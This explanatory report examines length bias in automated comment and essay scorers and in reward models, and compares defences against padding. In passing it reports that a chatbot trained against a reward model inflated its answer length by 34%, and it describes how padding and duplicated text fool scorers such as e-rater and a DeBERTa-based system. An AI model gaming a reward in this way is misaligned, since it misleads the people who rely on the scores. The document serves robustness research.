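A length-dependent classifier can distort research in the same way whenever the groups being compared write comments of different lengths. For example, in Diakopoulos's figures, New York Times Picks were about 1.6 times as long as other comments, or about two thirds of a doubling. If a classifier's score rises by 0.05 each time length doubles and quality stays the same, it would score Picks about 0.03 higher than other comments of equal quality. The false difference would be about 0.07 if a researcher compared Picks with the poor Yahoo comments that Kolhatkar and Taboada used, which were little more than a third as long.

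Editors do choose Picks for their quality, so some of the measured difference would be real. The risk is greater when the answer is uncertain, such as when a researcher asks whether people write better comments after the newspaper picks one of theirs. If being picked only encourages them to write more, and their comments grow from 70 to 100 words, the same classifier's scores would rise by about 0.03. The researcher could wrongly conclude that being picked makes people write better.

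Switching classifiers during a study of several years can cause a similar error. Suppose a researcher uses Perspective for comments up to 2026 and a language model after that. If the language model depends more on length, sites with long comments will seem to improve compared with sites with short ones. The researcher could detect the difference by scoring some of the old comments with both tools, but only while Perspective is still running.

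Yue suggests a placebo test, which calculates the trend using only comments that people have judged non-toxic and so should find little or nothing. Among those comments, the share that Haiku flagged still rose by 1.02 points per level, while the share that a single human rater flagged rose by just 0.01. A similar test for Picks could check whether the classifier still scores later comments higher among those that raters judged equally constructive, provided the ratings are reliable.

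If the check fails, the researcher can correct the result with human ratings. A simple version starts with the classifier's average score for a group, then adds the average difference between human ratings and classifier scores in a random sample of that group:

$$\text{corrected average} = \text{classifier's average} + \text{average of (human rating} - \text{classifier's score)}$$

Suppose the classifier gives comments written after a Pick an average score of 0.60 and earlier ones 0.55. In random samples, human ratings average 0.04 below the classifier's scores for the later comments and 0.01 above them for the earlier ones. Both corrected averages are 0.56, so the apparent improvement disappears. The sample has to include both groups so that each can be corrected separately, because a single correction based on all the comments would shift both averages equally and leave the false difference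 in place.

Yue developed a more efficient version called Threadsafe, in which people label the comments that affect the trend most and are hardest to predict. The method then corrects for some comments being more likely to be chosen than others. In simulated tests, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out the rise found using Haiku.

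## What makes a score hard to raise by padding?

Kolhatkar and colleagues warned that people could write long, low-quality comments to fool a model, but tested their models only on comments as originally posted. Developers have several ways to protect a score from padding, but nearly all the evidence on how well these work comes from essay scoring and reward models.

### The requirement and two measures

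For constructiveness, the requirement is that adding words without content must not raise the score. If *f* is the classifier and *x* a comment, then

$$f(x + \text{filler}) \le f(x)$$

The score may fall when someone adds filler, since filler makes a comment more tedious to read. It may also rise when someone adds a real reason, because that improves the comment.

For toxicity the inequality is reversed, so adding harmless words must not lower the score. An insult is still an insult when a polite paragraph follows it. The rule applies only when the added words don't change the meaning of the rest. If someone adds "is what he shouted at me" to an insult, the comment becomes a report of abuse, and its toxicity score should fall.

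Two measures show how far a classifier is from meeting the requirement. The first is the mean score change per 50 added words. If comment *i* receives *k* words of filler, and there are *N* comments, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{50}{k_i}\,\big(f(x_i + \text{filler}) - f(x_i)\big)$$

The second is the share of comments that padding moves across the threshold, so that the classifier accepts poor comments it had rejected or clears toxic comments it had flagged. Suppose 80 words of filler raise one poor comment's score from 0.40 to 0.48, and 50 words raise another's from 0.20 to 0.22. The scores rise by 0.05 and 0.02 per 50 words, for a mean of 0.035. With a threshold of 0.45, only the first comment crosses, so the share is 50%.

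An average score change can hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) therefore reports separately the share of texts whose scores rose after an edit and the share whose scores fell, and by how much. It also varies how much text is added and whether it goes at the start, middle or end.

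### What padding does to accuracy

In the invented example of 1,000 comments, the best classifier follows the text when it is clear and uses length when it is ambiguous, and it is right 86% of the time. If the writers of all 400 short poor comments pad them from 20 words to 100, the classifier accepts the 160 ambiguous ones it used to reject, and its accuracy falls to 70%. A classifier that ignores length and guesses on ambiguous comments stays at 74%.

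If only a share *p* of the short poor comments are padded, the accuracy of the classifier that uses length is

$$0.86 - 0.16p$$

This equals 0.74 when *p* is 0.75, so using length remains the better choice until three quarters of these writers pad. The page gets worse before that point, though. If all of them pad, the classifier accepts 230 poor comments instead of 70, while the classifier that ignores length accepts 130.

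If the score is the estimated chance that a comment is constructive, padding raises the scores of the 400 comments by about 0.26 per 50 words. Of the 376 comments that the classifier rejected before padding, 160 (43%) cross the threshold afterward.

Retraining on the padded comments would help only for a while. Every remaining short comment would be constructive, so the best new classifier would accept all of them and treat ambiguous long comments as poor. It would be right 79% of the time until people noticed that short comments were being accepted.

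### Essay scoring as a precedent

Nobody has published a count of how many commenters pad. Essay tests have a longer record, because companies have used automated scoring for decades and test-takers have strong reasons to look for weaknesses. The best-known system is e-rater, made by the American testing company ETS. In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues warned that it might score essays inaccurately if it were the only scoring method in high-stakes tests. Repeating sentences or whole paragraphs could raise an essay's score.

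*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a more extreme test. Perelman and three students wrote a program that turns one to three keywords into grammatical nonsense, such as "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." They submitted 38 of its essays to a practice website for the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, where e-rater scored them from 1 to 6. None scored below 4, and 16 scored 6. Fourteen of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words, close to the site's limit of 1,000.

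The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the essays weren't longer and shorter versions of the same text and were also full of rare words, which e-rater rewarded. But Perelman explains that length would matter because e-rater measured an essay's development and organisation by the number of its sections and their average length. Those measures go with good organisation in essays written in good faith, but meaningless text can raise them too.

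Real candidates may have exploited the same weakness. E-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human raters did. ETS researchers suggested, as one possible explanation, that coaching schools there had students memorise long passages to reproduce in the test. A human rater might notice such a passage was off topic, while e-rater would reward its grammar and structure.

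Neural networks did not remove the problem. Kabra and colleagues tested five scoring systems, four of them neural networks, on essays by American school pupils. Adding unrelated text raised the scores on average, even when it amounted to a quarter of the essay. Human raters lowered their scores for altered essays by 3 to 4 points on a 10-point scale. The raters knew the original essay's score, which probably made them look for faults, but that can't easily explain why their scores fell so much while the systems' scores rose.

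Pasting an essay twice also still raised its score in some systems. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, found that a scorer built on the transformer DeBERTa was "highly susceptible" to duplicated text, which raised its scores by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6.

Fewer people may pad comments than exam answers, because most have less to gain from a comment than from a university place. But a commenter can try again every day and see at once which comments reach the top.

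### Changing the training data

The simplest defence is to resample the training data so that constructive and poor comments have the same distribution of lengths. The developer sorts the comments into length bins and draws equal numbers of each class from every bin, much as Dixon and colleagues balanced identity terms within length buckets. In the invented example, this leaves 100 comments in each of the four groups and discards the other 600. Length no longer predicts the label in the remaining 400 comments, so a model trained on them becomes the 74% classifier.

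The developer can keep all 1,000 comments by weighting them so that each short constructive comment and each long poor one counts four times. But those 200 comments then carry half of the total weight, so a few wrong labels among them do more harm to the classifier.

The bins also have to be narrow. In a bin of 50 to 100 words, constructive comments might average 80 words and poor ones 65, so a model could still learn to use length.

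Balanced training data may not stop a large network from giving longer text higher scores. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and score for an ordinary reward model whose training data had no explicit preference for long answers. The paper treats this correlation as a shortcut, though some of it could be justified because the longer answers may have been better.

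Resampling can also leave padded comments out of the training data. The long poor comments in an archive are mostly rants and digressions, so the data may not include any one-line comments followed by 80 words of pleasantries.

A second defence is to add padded copies of poor comments to the training set, still labelled "poor", which directly teaches the model that extra words don't help. Suppose the developer adds a padded copy of each of the 400 short poor comments in the example. Long comments are now constructive only 44% of the time (400 of 900), and short ones still 20%, so the best classifier treats every ambiguous comment as poor. It is right 74% of the time on the original comments, and padding them doesn't change that. It accepts 30 poor comments instead of 130, but misses 230 constructive ones instead of 130. That trade-off might suit a site that promotes only a handful of comments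 a day.

However, padding only the poor comments creates a new shortcut. The model can learn that a filler phrase like "I wanted to share my view" is a sign of poor quality, and it will then give lower scores to constructive comments that contain such polite phrases. The developer should therefore pad constructive comments too, again without changing their labels, and use filler from many different sources.

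The closest experiment comes from essay scoring. *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* (2019) added essays with shuffled sentences and essays written for a different question to the training data, and the resulting system gave both kinds extremely low marks. A year later, Kabra and colleagues tested that system and four others against a wider range of edits and found none of them robust. Training on one kind of bad text evidently gives limited protection against others, so an auditor should test with filler that wasn't in the model's training data.

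### Subtracting the score expected at a given length

A developer can also correct the model's scores without retraining it, usually by subtracting the average score of comments of the same length. Each comment is then compared only with others as long as itself. This takes little computation and works with a model that the site doesn't own.

In the invented example, long comments have an average score of 0.80 and short ones 0.20:

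| Text of the comment | Long: score | Long: after subtraction | Short: score | Short: after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks constructive | 0.97 | +0.17 | 0.69 | +0.49 |
| Ambiguous | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Looks poor | 0.31 | −0.49 | 0.03 | −0.17 |

Subtracting the average score for comments of the same length meets the requirement, because padding no longer raises any score. But it also ranks a long comment that looks constructive well below a short one that looks equally good. Long comments have a high average score partly because most of them really are better, and the subtraction removes that difference too.

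The correction should instead subtract only the effect of length at equal quality. A developer can estimate this effect from how much padding changes comments' scores, or from a regression that includes reliable ratings of content. In the example, the developer also has to subtract it from the log-odds rather than the probability, because length multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the text says. Long and short comments with equally good text then get the same score.

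Subtracting the effect of length has worked well for ranking chatbots. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that uses a regression to predict a judge's preferences, then removes the length term. The adjusted results agreed better with human preferences than the original ones. But *CoLD* (2025), which studies models that score the steps of mathematical solutions, found that penalising length alone made the chosen solutions shorter but no more likely to be correct, and sometimes less likely. The paper suggests that the penalty removed useful steps along with redundant ones.

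Other researchers build the correction into training. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* first fits a separate model to the relation between length and score, then trains the scorer to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = |\rho(r, \hat{r})| + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}$$

Here *r* is the scorer's output, *r̂* is the score that the separate model predicts, and *ρ* is the correlation between them. The second term penalises disagreement with human preferences. Training switches between the two models every eight steps, so that the separate model adapts as the scorer changes.

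The first term could do harm if applied to comments, because it would penalise even a classifier that matched every label. Calculating the correlation separately for constructive comments and for poor ones would avoid this.

### Training beside a length-only model

Another method lets a second model absorb the effect of length during training and then discards it. It is known as a product of experts. The developer trains the main classifier together with a length-only model and multiplies their predictions. If *m* is the main model's probability that a comment is constructive and *ℓ* is the length-only model's, the combined probability is

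$$P = \frac{m\,\ell}{m\,\ell + (1-m)(1-\ell)}$$

The training procedure compares *P* with the raters' labels. After training, the developer removes the length-only model, and the site uses *m* as the score.

In the invented example, *ℓ* is 0.8 for a long ambiguous comment. The combined prediction should also be 0.8, because 80% of such comments are constructive, and the formula gives that value when *m* is 0.5. The length-only model already accounts for the difference between long and short comments, so the combined prediction would not improve if the main model learned it too. If the text looks constructive, *m* is 0.9 at either length, and *P* is 0.97 for a long comment and 0.69 for a short one, the same as for the best classifier. The main model on its own is the 74% classifier, but it has learned from all 1,000 comments.

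This works so well because length and text are independent evidence in the example. In real comments, longer texts contain more reasons, so the length-only model can account for some of their effect. The main model may then learn to give reasons too little weight.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, tried the method on reward models. Their second model didn't receive the length as such. It was a much smaller network with a higher learning rate, and they added random noise to its input to disrupt the meaning, so that it would pick up simple patterns like length. They used three main models:

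| Main model | Correlation of score with length, ordinary training | With the second model |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Alpaca | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The correlations fell by 16% to 24%. Accuracy at predicting human preferences stayed at about 67% for BLOOMZ, the only model with published accuracy figures. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it.

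They also ran something close to a padding test by training a chatbot based on Alpaca to raise its reward, much as a commenter might keep trying to raise a score. The chatbot's answers grew by 34% when it was trained with the ordinary reward model and by 14% with the corrected one. Human judges preferred the answers from the chatbot trained with the corrected model in 57% of comparisons, counting ties as half, so the shorter answers were at least no worse.

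Later methods haven't obviously done much better. The best method compared in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* lowered the correlation only from 0.533 to 0.468. The two sets of figures come from different models and data, and neither measures how padding changes the scores, so a developer who adopts such a method should still test for that.

### Scoring passages separately

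The defences so far are meant to change what a model learns, but none comes with a guarantee. Scoring the parts of a comment separately can provide one, because the rule for combining the scores limits how much extra text can raise the overall score.

For toxicity, the comment gets the score of its worst passage:

$$\text{toxicity}(x) = \max\big(f(p_1), f(p_2), \ldots, f(p_k)\big)$$

When a comment's score is the maximum of its passages' scores, adding a harmless passage can't lower it. An average would allow dilution, because one passage at 0.9 and nine at 0.1 average only 0.18. The maximum here is the final score, so no later layer can turn it into a measure of length, as can happen with the maxima inside a network with max-pooling. This guarantee holds only if new text leaves the existing passages unchanged, so passages should follow sentence boundaries rather than fixed word counts.

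The cost falls on people who write long, harmless comments. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless passages, independently of one another, it flags a ten-passage comment with a probability of

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

One higher threshold for all comments is safer than raising the threshold only for longer comments to compensate for their length, though the site will miss some borderline insults. If only longer comments had a higher threshold, an insult that the site flags on its own could pass as part of a longer comment, which is the weakness the method was meant to remove.

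Separate scoring also loses context. Perspective and the BERT models tested in HateCheck often flagged comments that quoted hate speech to object to it, and a model that sees only the quotation is even more likely to make this mistake. A site can limit these errors by sending a comment to a moderator when its worst passage scores high but the whole comment scores low.

The worst passage is no guide to constructiveness, and neither is the sum of all passage scores. If a model gives each empty sentence 0.05, ten of them add 0.5. A better rule is to list the distinct points that a comment makes, such as reasons, facts and relevant experiences, and add up their values, counting repeated points once:

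$$\text{constructiveness}(x) = \sum_{\text{distinct points } q} v(q)$$

A score that counts distinct points is hard to raise by padding. The comment "Keep the night bus, because hospital staff finish after the last train" makes one point, and restating it or adding a greeting doesn't add another. Adding that a taxi home costs two hours' wages does, so the score should rise.

A score that counts distinct points depends on recognising what a point is. E-rater's section count was meant to measure how far a writer had developed an argument, but it counted any section as development. A language model can check whether two sentences make the same point, but it may count an irrelevant or invented fact as a new point. Capping the number of points counted would reduce the incentive to list many weak ones.

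Some evidence suggests that language models can detect repetition. When Hu and colleagues pasted an answer three times, GPT-4 chose the original more often than the repeated version. It also tended to reject answers full of broad, unrelated details. However, this was one model from 2023 choosing between answers, and some of the newer judges in Soumik's test preferred padded text.

### Asking for reasons instead of an overall grade

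A rubric is a list of specific questions for the model to answer, such as whether the comment gives a reason, cites evidence or describes a relevant experience. The characteristics that Kolhatkar and colleagues' workers ticked could serve as one. A second step turns the answers into a score. Length can still affect each answer, but the general look of a long text has less influence when the model has to identify a reason.

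Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system of this type. It marks short answers about workplace and study situations, for example how two students could have planned a group project better. Language models look for relevant behaviours in the answer, such as suggesting a way to resolve the conflict, and a regression fitted to human ratings weights the results into a score from 1 to 5. The 545 answers in the test averaged 54 words, about the length of many comments. The researchers added four kinds of text:

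| Added text | Average words added | Change in average score | Change per 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the answer | 53 | −0.29 | −0.27 |
| A statement of the skill being tested | 8 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| A summary of the situation | 42 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 12 | +0.17 | +0.71 |

Duplication lowered the scores, unlike in the DeBERTa system, and adding a summary that made the answers 77% longer had no measurable effect. The stock sentence raised the scores slightly. Being respectful is relevant to many of the situations, so the sentence isn't pure filler, but candidates can memorise it and use it everywhere. A comment rubric would have the same problem with all-purpose reasons such as "this wastes taxpayers' money".

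The last column also shows a limit of the first padding measure. Adding one twelve-word sentence produced the rise of 0.17, but there is no evidence that adding four would produce four times as much. The measure is more reliable when the test adds at least 50 words.

The system also gave much lower scores to off-topic answers. When Walsh and Ivan matched answers with questions about a different skill, the average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69. With a different question about the same skill, it fell only to 2.38, so a well-written answer to the wrong question still earned some credit. A comment classifier that never sees the article couldn't tell a relevant reason from one pasted in from another discussion.

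These results cover one system, and both researchers work for the company that runs the assessment. They didn't test the same language models without the rubric, so the rubric may not explain all of the results. It also takes more computing time, since answering several questions about each comment takes longer than giving one overall grade.

### Length limits and human review

A length limit caps how much padding can raise a score, though it doesn't improve the classifier. If a score rises by 0.05 each time length doubles, padding a 20-word comment to 1,000 words adds 0.28, but padding it to 150 words adds only 0.15. A 150-word limit wouldn't help in the invented example, where 100 words are enough, and it would affect good writers first. The New York Times Picks that Diakopoulos studied averaged 127 words, so many must have been longer than 150.

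ETS chose human review as its defence against repeated text. According to a 2014 chapter by Powers, Burstein and colleagues, also called *Stumping e-rater*, later versions of the system flag such essays and send them directly to human raters, without an automatic score. ETS also developed flags for essays that are off topic, restate the question or are unusually long or short. It later added a flag for essays generated by Perelman's program, but the updated e-rater still gave the flagged nonsense moderate to high scores. In one set of 20,000 such essays, about 75% received a 5. Perelman objects that no candidate could use his program in an exam, and that the flag would probably miss students who had learned to inflate their prose by hand.

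A comment site can choose what to review without recognising filler. It can score each comment with two classifiers, one that uses length and one that doesn't, and have moderators read the comments that would be accepted only because they are long. In the invented example, these are the ambiguous long comments, 200 out of 1,000. If the moderators always agree with the raters, overall accuracy rises from 86% to 90%. If all the short poor comments are then padded, the moderators read 360 comments instead of 200, but accuracy stays at 90%. Real moderators would sometimes disagree with the raters, so the gain would be smaller.

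### Does this penalise thorough writers?

Removing length discards real evidence. In the invented example, the best classifier misses 24 of the 400 long constructive comments, while the one that ignores length misses 104. Ignoring length helps people who write short constructive comments, reducing misses from 46 to 26 out of 100, but there are fewer of them. Some corrections go further and penalize length. Subtracting the average score did so in the example, and Fein and colleagues found a similar bias in several newer reward models.

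A score can meet this requirement and still reward thorough writers, because it only has to avoid rewarding words that add nothing, and a thorough writer's extra words add something. When Hu and colleagues asked for detailed answers, GPT-4 chose them over ordinary ones, and it chose ordinary answers over concise ones. A score based on distinct points would also reward the extra information. Relying on length is also unfair to careful writers. An advocate of automated scoring found that several early systems gave Lincoln's 271-word Gettysburg Address only 2s and 3s.

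The long comments that the length-blind classifier newly misses are all ambiguous to it, so a classifier that judged content better would recover them. If the ratio of clear to misleading text stays at nine to one, the share of ambiguous comments would have to fall from 40% to 10% for a classifier without length to reach 86% accuracy. Until classifiers can judge content that well, ignoring length lowers accuracy and is worthwhile only where enough people pad. A site can look for signs of padding by checking whether poor comments grow longer after the ranking starts.
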